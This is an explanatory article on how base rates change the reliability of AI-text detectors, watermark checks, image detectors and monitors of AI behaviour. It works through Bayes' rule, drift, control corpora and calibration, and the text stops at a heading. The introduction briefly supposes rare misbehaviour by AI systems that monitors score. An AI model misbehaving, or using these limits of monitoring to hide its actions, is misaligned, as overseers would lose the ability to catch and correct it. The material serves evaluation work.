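# How the reliability of AI detectors changes with the base rate of what they look for

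## What a flag is worth at different base rates

An AI detector is a program that examines an item and either flags it or lets it pass. Most detectors look for content that an AI system produced, such as an essay, a web page or a picture of a face. Others, called monitors, check what an AI system is doing for signs of misbehaviour. Schools, publishers, online platforms and AI companies run detectors, and they tend to judge a detector by its error rates, meaning the share of true cases it misses and the share of innocent items it flags.

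What a flag is worth depends on both the detector's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of checked items that really are positive (AI-written, for example). If nearly all the items are human-written, even a low error rate on human writing can produce more false flags than there are AI texts to find.

The problem is older than AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of how people rely on AI advice, repeats the textbook case from breast cancer screening. A mammogram picks up 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. About 1% of the women screened have cancer, so only about 7% of those with a positive result have it. Physicians asked for this probability have mistakenly answered 80%.

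### Four kinds of detector

To build a trained classifier, a developer gathers texts already labelled human or AI, fits a model to tell them apart, and chooses the score above which the program flags a text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) scored 5.1 million web pages with one such classifier, Open Pangram, which is a fine-tuned small language model.

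Perplexity-based methods don't need labelled examples. Perplexity is low when a language model assigns high probability to the words that come next, and machine-written prose tends to have low perplexity. Visokay and colleagues also used Binoculars, which compares readings from two language models. They used it only on English pages because it caught 15% of the non-English AI texts in a multilingual benchmark. People also write predictable prose. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors flagged, on average, 61% of 91 English-exam essays that non-native speakers had written without AI. The essays that all seven flagged had markedly lower perplexity.

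A watermark check looks for a pattern that the AI provider added while the model was writing. As Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains, a model often has several equally good next words, and a secret key and the last few words can determine the choice instead of an ordinary random number. Anyone with the key can later test a text for the pattern.

A monitor of AI behaviour is often a second model that scores the first model's actions or written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Such misbehaviour may occur only once in many thousands of tasks, or less often.

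All four end in a threshold and a verdict, so the same arithmetic serves for all of them.

### The counts behind every measure

Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-written texts and 0.5% of human-written ones, and it checks 100,000 texts, of which 1% are AI-written.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written (positive) | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Human-written (negative) | 495 | 98,505 | 99,000 |
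| Total | 1,395 | 98,605 | 100,000 |

The rows give the detector's error rates. Sensitivity is the share of positives that the detector flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags, here 495 of 99,000, or 0.5%. Some papers instead report specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate.

The rates a user needs come from the columns. Precision, which medical writers call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged items that are true positives, here 900 of 1,395, or 65%. The false-discovery rate is the remaining 35%. The false-omission rate is the share of unflagged items that are actually positive, 100 of 98,605, or 0.1%.

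Changing the mix of the pile changes percentages calculated down a column, which combines both kinds of text, but not those calculated across a row, which holds only one. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, also depends on the mix, though less obviously. It is 99.4% here, but a program that never flags anything would score 99.0% on the same pile.

There is no need to draw up the table every time. Write π for the base rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate. True flags then make up a share πs of all items and false flags a share (1 − π)f, and precision is the true flags divided by all the flags. This is Bayes' rule:

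precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Dividing the true flags by the false ones gives the odds form, which is easier to do in one's head:

odds that a flag is right = π/(1 − π) × s/f

The term π/(1 − π) is the odds that an item is positive before the detector is run, which are 1 to 99 at a base rate of 1%. The term s/f is the likelihood ratio of a flag, or how many times more likely a flag is for a positive item than for a negative one. For the imaginary detector it is 90/0.5, or 180. A flag multiplies the odds by this ratio, so 1 to 99 becomes 180 to 99, which is a probability of 180/279, or 65%, as before. A clean verdict has a likelihood ratio of (1 − s)/(1 − f), about 0.1 here, so it cuts the odds that a text is AI-written roughly tenfold, whatever they were before.

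Many detectors report a percentage, such as "98% AI-generated", but this doesn't remove the need to consider the base rate. Schnell points out that the number may be a similarity score or an estimated fraction of AI-generated sentences rather than a probability. Even a calibrated score, where 98% of the items scored 98% are positive, depends on the base rate in the data used to calibrate it. If the developer calibrated the score on an even mix of human and AI texts, it needs correcting for any other mix.

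### From one in ten thousand to four in five

Here is the same detector on 100,000 texts at seven base rates.

| Base rate | True flags | False flags | Precision | False-omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9 | 500 | 2% | 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 500 | 15% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 900 | 495 | 65% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 450 | 95% | 1.1% |
| 25% | 22,500 | 375 | 98% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 45,000 | 250 | 99% | 9% |
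| 80% | 72,000 | 100 | 99.9% | 29% |

The number of false flags barely changes over the top three rows, because nearly all the texts in each are human-written, but the number of true flags falls with the base rate. Half of all flags are right when the base rate is 0.55%, or one AI text in 181, and below that most are wrong. By the odds form, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 9,000 for nine flags in ten to be right at a base rate of 0.1%. With sensitivity still at 90%, that requires a false-positive rate of 0.01%, one-fiftieth of the rate assumed here.

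Other illustrations with different numbers also show low precision at low base rates. Schnell imagines 10,000 essays and a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. If 1% of the essays are AI-written, the detector produces 95 true flags and 495 false ones, for a precision of 16%. Precision rises to 95% if half the essays are AI-written. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) assumes a 1% base rate, 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, which gives a precision of about 48%.

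These figures are calculated from assumed rates. Measured cases are scarce because people who can already tell which flags are false have little need for a detector. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) reports one from finance. The detector scanned the prices of S&P 500 futures for sudden moves, which were supposed to mark official announcements such as inflation figures, and the researchers checked every hit against the official release dates. On the Federal Reserve's meeting dates, the base rate and precision were both 100%. On the first Friday of each month, the usual day for American job figures, the base rate was 82% and precision was 91%. On business days 6 to 16 of each month, when the researchers looked for inflation releases, the base rate was 10.5% and precision was 18%.

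Averaging the two good results would have given an expected 95.5% on that last set of days, while Bayes' rule predicted 17.7%. The agreement between prediction and measurement is slightly less impressive than it looks, because Huang and colleagues used the sensitivity they had measured on each set of dates, which varied from 90% on the Federal Reserve's dates to about two thirds on the others. They calculated the false-positive rate, 36%, from the detector's rule. Despite that high rate, the detector had looked flawless on the Federal Reserve's dates because they included no negatives for it to flag by mistake.

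As the base rate rises, flags become more reliable, but passing the check becomes weaker evidence that a text is human-written. The lower half of the table shows this: about 9% of the texts that pass are AI-written at a base rate of 50%, and 29% are at 80%. Eliminating false positives would leave the figure at 80% unchanged at 29%, because it depends almost entirely on the tenth of AI texts that the detector misses.

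Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from near zero before 2022. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. On 100,000 pages at that 24% base rate, the imaginary detector would raise 380 false flags and miss 2,400 AI pages. The base rate was 11.6% on the most heavily linked domains, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least linked, which include small businesses and personal sites. The detector's precision would be similar for both groups (96% and 99%), but its false-omission rate would nearly triple, from 1.3% on the most linked domains to 3.7% on the least linked.

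The 24% includes pages that a model only revised. A school that forbids AI drafting but allows AI proofreading has a different positive class, and therefore a different base rate and sensitivity, so it can't take either number from a study that defined positives differently.

### Two image detectors with the same accuracy

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, September 2026) compared two image detectors on 2,000 pictures of faces, half photographs and half synthetic. AIDE-PROGAN is a single model that anyone can download. QUORUM, which Singh and colleagues built, is an ensemble that combines five scores, including AIDE-PROGAN's, from three detectors. Each was right on 94.7% of the pictures.

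AIDE-PROGAN caught 901 of the 1,000 synthetic faces and flagged 7 of the 1,000 real ones, while the ensemble caught 960 and flagged 66. The ensemble therefore caught 59 more fakes but also wrongly flagged 59 more real faces, so the two detectors are equally accurate on an even mix. The ensemble's F1 score, a common average of precision and sensitivity, was slightly higher, at 0.948 to 0.944.

If 1% of the pictures in a stream are synthetic, the ensemble still finds 59 more fakes per 100,000 pictures than AIDE-PROGAN, but it raises 5,841 more false flags. Precision is 0.57 for AIDE-PROGAN and 0.13 for the ensemble.

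Singh and colleagues write that this reverses how one should read the balanced results. That is fair as a remark about which detector to run, since the base rate determines whether precision or the reliability of a clean verdict matters more. But the ranking on each measure is the same at every base rate. AIDE-PROGAN has the higher precision, even in the balanced set (0.99 against 0.94 for the ensemble), and the ensemble's clean verdicts are more reliable. If 80% of the pictures were synthetic, 15% of those the ensemble passed would be fakes, against 29% for AIDE-PROGAN.

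The 0.57 precision is calculated from the balanced test and rests on seven false positives. A 95% interval around 7 in 1,000 runs from about 0.3% to 1.4%, which would put precision at a 1% base rate anywhere from 39% to 76%. Even the low end is well above the ensemble's precision. A worse problem, which Singh and colleagues report themselves, is that the real and synthetic faces had different JPEG compression settings, so a program could have separated them without examining the pixels. On a second set of 80 screenshots, neither detector did measurably better than chance. The comparison still illustrates how a base rate affects precision for two sets of error rates, but it is very little evidence of how either detector would perform on other pictures.

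### What a watermark check fixes in advance

A classifier's false-positive rate has to be measured on human-made material, but the designer of a watermark check can calculate the rate because the check compares a text with what chance alone would produce.

*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known scheme called KGW, which uses a key and the preceding word to mark part of the vocabulary as "green" and makes the model choose green words more often. A person writing without the key uses them only by chance. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 words of human text should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of 7, so a check that flags only texts with more than 121 will flag about one human text in a thousand. The operator chooses the false-positive rate, and this determines the threshold. In *ByteMark* (2026), which presents another scheme,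 thresholds at two, three and four standard deviations correspond to rates of 2.28%, 0.135% and 0.003%. *TextSeal* (2026) gives a formula that converts any chosen rate into a threshold. The measured rate can be close to the chosen one. In the tests that *TextSeal2* (2026) reports, a chosen rate of 0.1% produced measured rates between 0.08% and 0.13% on unwatermarked answers from a language model.

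The calculated false-positive rate can also be too low, because the calculation assumes that every word is a fresh draw, and repeated phrases break that assumption. In *ByteMark*, counting every repetition raised the rate from 2.28% to 5.1% on Chinese text. Dao and colleagues found that many schemes guarantee their rate only as an average over all the keys a provider might draw, whereas a provider draws one key and keeps it. If nine keys in ten never flag human writing and the tenth flags 10% of it, the average is 1%, but a provider that drew the tenth key would wrongly flag 10% of human writing. They tested 1,000 keys per scheme at a nominal rate of 1%. For the worst scheme, on its worst dataset, 17% of the keys had a real rate above 1.5%. A much stricter threshold, nominally 0.0025%, removed all of these bad keys and reduced sensitivity only slightly on long passages for most schemes.

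That remedy doesn't extend to the main detector for SynthID-Text, the Google watermark that Anthropic has adapted for Claude. There is no formula for its score, so its operator has to set the threshold from a sample of unwatermarked text. Dao and colleagues set the threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary web text, then ran the detector on Python code. With the average key, it flagged over a third of the files that had no watermark. At a base rate of 10%, raising the false-positive rate from 1% to one third lowers the highest possible precision from 92% to 25%. The companies don't publish the details of the detectors they run, so it is unknown whether those have the same fault.

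Even if a watermark detector has exactly the false-positive rate its operator chose, its precision still depends on the base rate. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, imagine screening a million documents, one in a thousand of them watermarked, with 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The detector correctly flags 900 documents and wrongly flags 999, for a precision of 47%. The relevant base rate is the share of texts carrying the particular watermark being checked. This is lower than the share of AI-written texts wherever people use more than one company's models, because each provider has its own key.

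A watermark check's design doesn't guarantee its sensitivity. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports tests of SynthID-Text with false positives held at 1%. The check caught 39% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 56% to 59% at 400 tokens, but on code it did barely better than chance. At 200 tokens, a clean verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 0.6, so it lowers the odds that a passage is watermarked by only about 40%. Anthropic states that its check can't confirm that a person wrote a text, and OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public checking tool that gives no definite result when it finds no mark.

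*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* goes further and says that, for detectors in general, failing to find signs of manipulation is no evidence of authenticity. That is too strong for the generators a detector has been tested on. If its sensitivity to their output is 90%, a clean result lowers the odds of manipulation by about a factor of ten. But the warning is right when a generator is new to the detector and sensitivity is no higher than the false-positive rate, as may happen, because the likelihood ratio is then close to 1.

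### Three things that can move

Precision depends on the base rate, the false-positive rate and the sensitivity, and each of them can change while the other two stay put.

Prior shift (or label shift) is a change in the base rate without a change in what either kind of item looks like. For example, more students might start using AI, while AI essays and human essays each read as they did before. The detector's error rates then stay the same, and its new precision can be calculated with Bayes' rule.

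Drift is a change in what the items look like. If people pick up phrases from the models they use, the negatives have drifted, and the false-positive rate changes with them. Moving a detector to a different kind of material has the same effect, even if no time has passed. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram raised fewer false positives than Binoculars on .gov and .edu pages, but more on .com pages. If a new model writes in a style new to the detector, or users learn to disguise its output, the positives have drifted and sensitivity changes.

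The next table starts the imaginary detector at a base rate of 10% and then changes one number at a time.

| What changed | Base rate | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Share flagged | Precision | False-omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 90% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 95% | 1.1% |
| AI writing became rare | 1% | 90% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 65% | 0.1% |
| Human writing drifted | 10% | 90% | 2% | 10.8% | 83% | 1.1% |
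| AI writing drifted | 10% | 50% | 0.5% | 5.5% | 92% | 5.3% |
| AI writing became less common | 5.6% | 90% | 0.5% | 5.5% | 91% | 0.6% |

When human writing drifts, a detector's flags become less reliable, but the drift does not affect its clean verdicts. Drift in AI writing mainly makes the clean verdicts less reliable, and nobody checks those because people investigate only the texts that were flagged.

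Schnell lists several changes that are happening at once: companies replace their models, writers adapt to the tools, and people edit machine drafts that another model may then edit again. An operator without fresh labelled samples sees only the share of items flagged, and can't tell from it which change caused a shift. In both of the last two rows of the table, that share has fallen from 9.5% to 5.5%. In one row, people are using AI less and the detector works as well as before. In the other, they are using AI as much as before but the detector now misses half of it, so a text that passes is about nine times as likely to be AI-written as in the first case.

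## Measuring the false-positive rate on the material actually checked

Precision depends on three numbers, and the false-positive rate is the easiest of them for an operator to measure. The operator runs the detector on texts that are certainly negative and counts how many it flags. The difficulty is mostly in choosing those texts, which first requires deciding what "negative" means.

### Whether polished text is a positive

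When a student writes an essay and a language model then tidies the sentences, the result is neither clearly human-written nor clearly AI-written. Someone has to decide which class it belongs in before anyone can calculate an error rate.

Saha and Feizi (2025) drew attention to this in *Almost AI, Almost Human*. They took 300 human-written texts of six kinds, including speeches and paper abstracts, and had five language models polish each one in 11 ways. Four of the instructions asked for changes ranging from "extremely minor" to "major", and the other seven asked for a fixed share of the words to change, from 1% to 75%. After discarding versions whose meaning had changed too much, they had about 14,700 texts, which they called APT-Eval. They ran 12 detectors on these texts, each at the threshold that best separated purely human from purely AI text.

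Most of the detectors flagged between 1% and 8% of the untouched originals. GLTR, an older detector that relies on how predictable the words are, flagged 7% of the originals but 41% of the versions in which GPT-4o had made extremely minor changes. When the small model Llama-2-7B made the extremely minor changes instead, the commercial detector ZeroGPT flagged 32% of the texts, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%. Heavier polishing often made little difference. For example, one detector flagged 48% of the texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing.

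The Llama-2 figures probably make the detectors look worse than they were. Only 744 of Llama-2's 1,200 possible versions under the four worded instructions were in the final set, against 1,152 for GPT-4o, which suggests that the small model made bigger changes than the instructions asked for. But the pattern also appears with other polishing models and in Arabic. Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025), in *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, repeated the experiment with 400 Arabic articles. The commercial detector Originality.AI wrongly flagged 8% of the originals, and 88% after either of two models had polished them at the 10% setting.

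Newer commercial detectors make fewer mistakes on human writing that AI hasn't touched, but they still flag human writing that AI has polished. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero on 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and neither flagged any. After Gemini 3 Flash refined the same abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. The researchers had asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human, so it was rewriting the abstracts, not just checking their spelling.

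Karr and colleagues present the 64% as a false-positive risk for honest writers, but note that it is also Pangram's sensitivity if refined abstracts count as AI text. The second reading better describes what the detector does, because a model had rewritten the abstracts, and Pangram's scores ranked a refined abstract above an original 98% of the time. A detector score can't establish whether the rewriting was an offence, because that depends on the school's rules.

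Whether AI-polished essays count as AI text or human text changes every number that goes into Bayes' rule. Suppose that of 10,000 essays, 7,000 are untouched by AI, 2,000 are AI-polished and 1,000 are AI-written. A detector that flags 0.5% of the untouched essays, 40% of the polished ones and 90% of the AI-written ones raises 1,735 flags under either classification.

| | Only AI-written essays are positive | Polished essays are positive too |
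|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 57% |
| False-positive rate | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| Precision | 52% | 98% |
| False-omission rate | 1.2% | 16% |

Under the narrow definition, the false-positive rate also depends on what share of the negatives are polished. If polishing becomes more common, the rate rises even though the detector flags each kind of essay as often as before. A school that permits polishing can learn very little from a vendor's rate measured on untouched text.

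Real data show the same dependence. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on the essays in nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. GPTZero labels a text "human", "mixed" or "AI written" and attaches a confidence level. It gave a high-confidence "AI written" label to 0.1% to 0.3% of essays in each of the three admission years before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and to 29% in 2025. With "mixed" and lower-confidence labels included, the figures were 1.0% to 1.6% and 54%.

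Some recent tools score a text instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. EditLens, which *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) examines, classes a text as human if it scores below 0.16, AI-generated if it scores above 0.63, and edited in between. *MixDetect* (2026) introduces a system that scores AI editing word by word. The total score rises after a model edits a text but barely changes when one person edits another's. This is encouraging, though someone still has to decide how much AI editing to allow.

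*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) sorts documents into four kinds, according to whether a human or an AI supplied the ideas and whether a human or an AI wrote the prose. It reports a false-positive rate of 0.00% for Pangram 4.1 on fully human documents, but does not score the detector on human ideas in AI prose, the combination at issue in most disputes about AI polishing.

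### A control corpus from the same source

Once the definition is fixed, the operator needs a control corpus, a set of items known to be negative. The best control items come from the same source as the items to be checked, but date from before capable models were available. Isley and colleagues had an almost ideal control corpus in the 2020 to 2022 applications, which came from the same programme and answered largely the same essay questions. ChatGPT came out one day before the 2022 deadline, which left applicants little time to use it.

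The October 2026 web study by Visokay and colleagues shows how much the source of the text can matter. They set Open Pangram's threshold for English so that it flagged 1% of the human texts in a benchmark. Then they ran it on pages from 30 Common Crawl scans of the web between January 2019 and December 2021. Common Crawl is the public archive that also supplied their recent pages. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the pages in English and at least one other language.

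Open Pangram had a sensitivity of 72% on one benchmark of fully AI-generated English text. With that sensitivity and a base rate of 24%, a false-positive rate of 1% would give a precision of 96%. A false-positive rate of 4.5% would give 83%, and the 28.5% rate on bilingual pages would give 44%, so most flags on those pages would be wrong.

An average over the whole corpus would have hidden this. Even among English-only pages, the rate varied from 2.2% on .edu sites to 5.2% on .com sites and 7.9% on the most heavily linked domains. The false positives also clustered within sites, which suggests that Open Pangram was reacting more to page templates than to the prose. Binoculars, the perplexity-based detector, flagged only 2.8% of the bilingual pages, so those pages weren't hard for every detector.

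Some of the flagged pages could have been machine-written, since language models existed before 2022, though few people used them to write web pages. To check, Visokay and colleagues ran a commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the old pages, drawn at random in equal numbers from the 30 scans. Pangram 4 flagged two pages, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged in the same sample. On a benchmark of AI text, Pangram 4 had missed only 4% of the texts that Open Pangram caught, so it should have flagged nearly all of the 1,593 pages if they had been AI-written.

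This is good evidence that the 1,593 flags were mistakes. It is somewhat weaker evidence that Pangram 4 makes only one mistake in 10,000 on the web at large. Writing for the company in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, Emi (2025) explains that it trains its detectors partly on difficult human texts found by searching internet-scale collections. Old web pages are the kind of text such a search would turn up. A private archive of student essays is a harder test, because the vendor is unlikely to have seen it.

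The control texts also have to go through the same processing as the live ones. Emi describes an early version of Pangram that did very well on Wikipedia articles from a ready-made dataset but badly on articles that staff had collected by hand. The dataset had garbled the phonetic spelling of names in the human-written articles, and the model had learned to use the garbling as a signal. PDFs can cause similar problems. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the documentation for Pangram 4.1 warns of errors from PDF extraction and excludes reference lists and AI translations from the detector's scope. A journal that checks PDFs should therefore build its control corpus from old PDFs, extract them with the same software, and strip the references from both the control papers and the submissions.

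Recent texts by trusted authors are a poor substitute because nobody can be sure they were written without AI. When Karr and colleagues ran Pangram on unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025, it flagged 15% overall, 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. Theologians may use AI more, or their prose may look more like a model's, and the flags alone don't show which.

Recent text that is certainly human is scarce because it has to come from people who write under observation or agree to work without AI. AITDNA, one of the benchmarks that Visokay and colleagues used, has 95 such texts. Archives from before 2022 are far larger, but using them assumes that people still write as they did then.

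### How many clean texts a claim needs

If a detector's true false-positive rate is f, the chance that it flags none of n independent human texts is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nf) when f is small. This chance falls to 5% when nf is about 3. So if the detector flags none of the n texts, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that f is below about 3/n.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources that AI search engines cite, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and reported a false-positive rate of zero for both. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. At a base rate of 1%, a detector with 90% sensitivity would have a precision of 100% if its false-positive rate were zero, but only 38% if it were 1.5%. The 306 old abstracts that neither detector flagged give an upper bound of about 1%. If a detector flagged none of AITDNA's 95 human texts, the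 bound would be about 3%.

Emi puts Pangram's overall false-positive rate at about 1 in 10,000. Supporting that figure for a particular kind of text takes about 30,000 human-written texts of that kind if none are flagged, 47,000 if one is, and 63,000 if two are. The two flags in 20,100 web pages put the upper limit for web pages at about 1 in 3,200, although the best single estimate is 1 in 10,000. With 90% sensitivity and a base rate of 0.1%, precision would be 90% if the false-positive rate were 1 in 10,000 and 74% if it were 1 in 3,200.

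The company says its large test sets contain 10,000 to 10 million texts, so the larger ones could support such a claim. Its own false-positive rates range from 0.004% for academic essays to 0.23% for recipes, so someone checking recipes should use the recipe rate.

These calculations assume that the texts are independent. Ten essays by one author provide less evidence than ten essays by ten authors, because a style that triggers the detector once may trigger it again. The usual correction divides the number of texts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of texts per author and r is the correlation between two texts by the same author in whether the detector flags them. Suppose a corpus has 30,000 essays, ten from each of 3,000 students, and r is 0.3. The divisor is 3.7, so the corpus is equivalent to about 8,100 independent essays. If the detector flags none of them, we can conclude only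 that the false-positive rate is below about 1 in 2,700. With the same grouping and correlation, it would take about 111,000 essays to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The same correction applies to web pages, grouped by site instead of by author.

### Testing the same person many times

When a school checks everything a student hands in, the chance of a false flag grows with each essay. At a false-positive rate of 1% per essay, the chance of at least one false flag over 40 independent essays is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%.

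Essays by one person aren't independent, and assuming they are can overstate how many students are falsely flagged. Suppose 2% of honest students write in a way that triggers the detector on 30% of their essays, while it flags 0.4% of everyone else's. The average is still about 1% per essay. Over 40 essays, about 17% of the students receive at least one false flag, roughly half as many as if the essays were independent, but students in the 2% group receive an average of 12 each.

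A teacher who treated those repeated flags as independent evidence, multiplying the odds by the full likelihood ratio each time, would badly overstate the case against an honest student. In this imaginary school, an honest student with one false flag has an 18% chance of another on the next essay, whereas the chance would be 1% if false flags were independent.

The admissions data give some idea of how strong the effect is, since every applicant wrote five essays. In 2022, Pangram flagged 2.8% of the essays when "mixed" labels counted. If flags were independent, 13.2% of applicants would have had at least one, but 11.9% did. In 2020 and 2021, the share was about half a point lower than independence would predict. The gaps are all in the expected direction, but each is only about as large as its sampling error and smaller than the imaginary school's would have been. Independence is therefore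 a fair approximation for five short essays on different questions. It may not hold over a whole degree, and a school can find out only by recording who wrote each text in its control corpus.

The calculation has to use the same unit throughout, whether essays or applicants. In 2025, GPTZero's strict label applied to 29% of essays but 56% of applicants. Isley and colleagues wanted to make statements about applicants, so they chose their settings by the false-positive rate per applicant. Only two of the six settings they compared on the full set of essays kept that rate below 1% on average.

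### Short texts

Many detectors score a text by averaging some measure over its words. Averages over fewer words vary more, so scores for short human texts are more spread out, and more of them can fall beyond a threshold chosen using long texts.

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out the size of the effect. If a threshold lies z standard deviations above the human average at length n₀, and that average doesn't itself depend on length, the false-positive rate at length n is

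1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀))

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. A rate of 1% corresponds to a z of 2.33. At half the original length the rate becomes 5%, and at a quarter of it 12%.

They then tested three detectors on Wikipedia articles, news and product reviews, cut to between 10 and 200 tokens. With a threshold meant to give 5% false positives at 200 tokens, Binoculars flagged 29% of human passages at 10 tokens. A simpler detector, which uses only the average probability that a language model gives to each token, flagged 1%, but it caught only a few per cent of the AI passages. Its false positives fell because human words look less predictable at the start of a passage, when the model has little context, so shorter human passages get lower average scores.

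An operator can't assume even the direction of the error. In the web study, Open Pangram's false-positive rate was highest on the longest pages (5.9%), while Binoculars' was highest on the shortest (6.9%).

The remedy that Janga and Zhan tested is to set a separate threshold for each length by conformal calibration, a method that uses only the ranking of the scores. The operator collects m human passages of about the same length as the text in question and counts how many of them score at least as high. Call that number k. Then

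p = (1 + k)/(m + 1)

and the detector flags the text if p is no greater than the chosen false-positive rate. With 999 calibration passages and a chosen rate of 1%, it flags a text only if at most nine of them score as high. If the new text is human and comes from the same source as the calibration passages, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance of a false flag is at most 1%. Nothing has to be assumed about the shape of the distribution.

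Across 300 random divisions of the data, using a separate threshold for each passage length kept every detector's average false-positive rate between 4.9% and 5.1% at every length, against a target of 5%. A single calibration can still miss its target. In simulations with a 1% target, calibrating on 100 passages produced actual rates from 0.02% to 3.7%, while calibrating on 1,000 narrowed the range to 0.5–1.8%. A valid threshold requires at least 99 calibration passages for a 1% target, and at least 9,999 in each length group for a target of 1 in 10,000.

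Even when false positives are controlled, a flag on a short text may provide little evidence. At 10 tokens, Binoculars flagged 10.5% of AI passages and about 5% of human ones, so a flag only about doubled the odds that a passage was AI-written. Janga and Zhan therefore add a rule for abstaining. The operator estimates sensitivity at each length from known AI passages, and if even the upper end of the estimate is below a chosen minimum, the system reports that the text is too short to judge. The false-positive guarantee still holds because the rule depends on the text's length and not on its score.

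With a minimum sensitivity of 50%, only Binoculars at 200 tokens passed, with a sensitivity of 59%. None passed when the minimum was 80%. The test used three freely available detectors on text from two small open models. Commercial detectors may well need less text, but the same procedure works for any detector that gives a score.

The guarantee covers only the mixture of texts used for calibration. At 50 tokens, the shared threshold for the simple probability detector gave an overall false-positive rate close to the promised 5%, but the rate was 13.2% on Wikipedia and 0.8% on news.

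### Non-native writers

The same problem arises with groups of people. In the 2023 experiment on non-native speakers' exam essays, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on TOEFL essays by Chinese students. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one detector flagged nearly 98% of these essays, while the detectors rarely flagged essays by native speakers. At the average false-positive rate of 61%, with a base rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 90%, only 14% of flags would be right.

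Those detectors are now outdated, and the comparison had a weakness that later researchers have tried to avoid. Two groups of writers can differ in topic and type of text as well as in their English. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) instead compared manuscripts by non-native authors with the same manuscripts after professional editing by native speakers. It tested 13 freely available detectors on 135,389 pairs, about 105,000 of them from before ChatGPT.

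Editing non-native English can lower or raise the false-positive rate, depending on the detector. For MAGE, a trained classifier, editing lowered the rate on the older manuscripts from 17% to 8%. But it raised the rate from 25% to 32% for Fast-DetectGPT and from 20% to 27% for LastDE+, both of which rely on a language model's probabilities. If non-native English as such set off these two detectors, editing should have lowered their rates too.

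The overall false-positive rates in this study ran from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a detector based on word ranks. The high rates reflect the thresholds more than the writers. Park and colleagues rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1 and set the threshold at 0.5 for all 13 detectors, and a detector that flags everything has its threshold in the wrong place. They also had no manuscripts by native authors, so they couldn't measure the gap between native and non-native authors.

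The evidence on current commercial detectors is better, though thin. Isley and colleagues studied essays of 250 to 500 words by applicants to a competitive master's programme, and found no sign of a higher false-positive rate among international applicants or those who had to take an English test. But the detector wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the earlier applicants, a few dozen people at most, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between groups. Length may also matter. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts shorter than its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). That paper is about autistic writers, who may also be at risk, though the evidence for this was still mostly anecdotal.

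A higher share of flags in one group doesn't prove that a detector is biased. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. Most of that gap probably reflects greater use of AI by international applicants, because false-positive rates on essays written before ChatGPT were low and showed no difference between the groups. The older essays are needed for this inference, since the 2025 flags alone can't distinguish greater AI use from a higher false-positive rate.

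The 3/n rule applies to each group separately. A school with 3,000 old essays and no flags among them can put the detector's overall false-positive rate below 0.1%, but if only 60 of the essays are by non-native writers, the rate for those students could still be as high as 5%.

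## Checking whether human writing has moved towards the style of models

A control corpus from before 2022 gives the right false-positive rate for today only if people still write as they did then. If they have picked up words and habits from the models they use, honest writers are now more likely to be wrongly flagged than the writers in that corpus.

It is hard to check whether human writing has moved towards the style of models, because a recent essay that reads like a model's work could come from a model or from a person who has absorbed the style. Essays by such people are negatives, and more of them mean a higher false-positive rate, whereas essays by models are positives, and more of them mean a higher base rate.

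### What published papers can show

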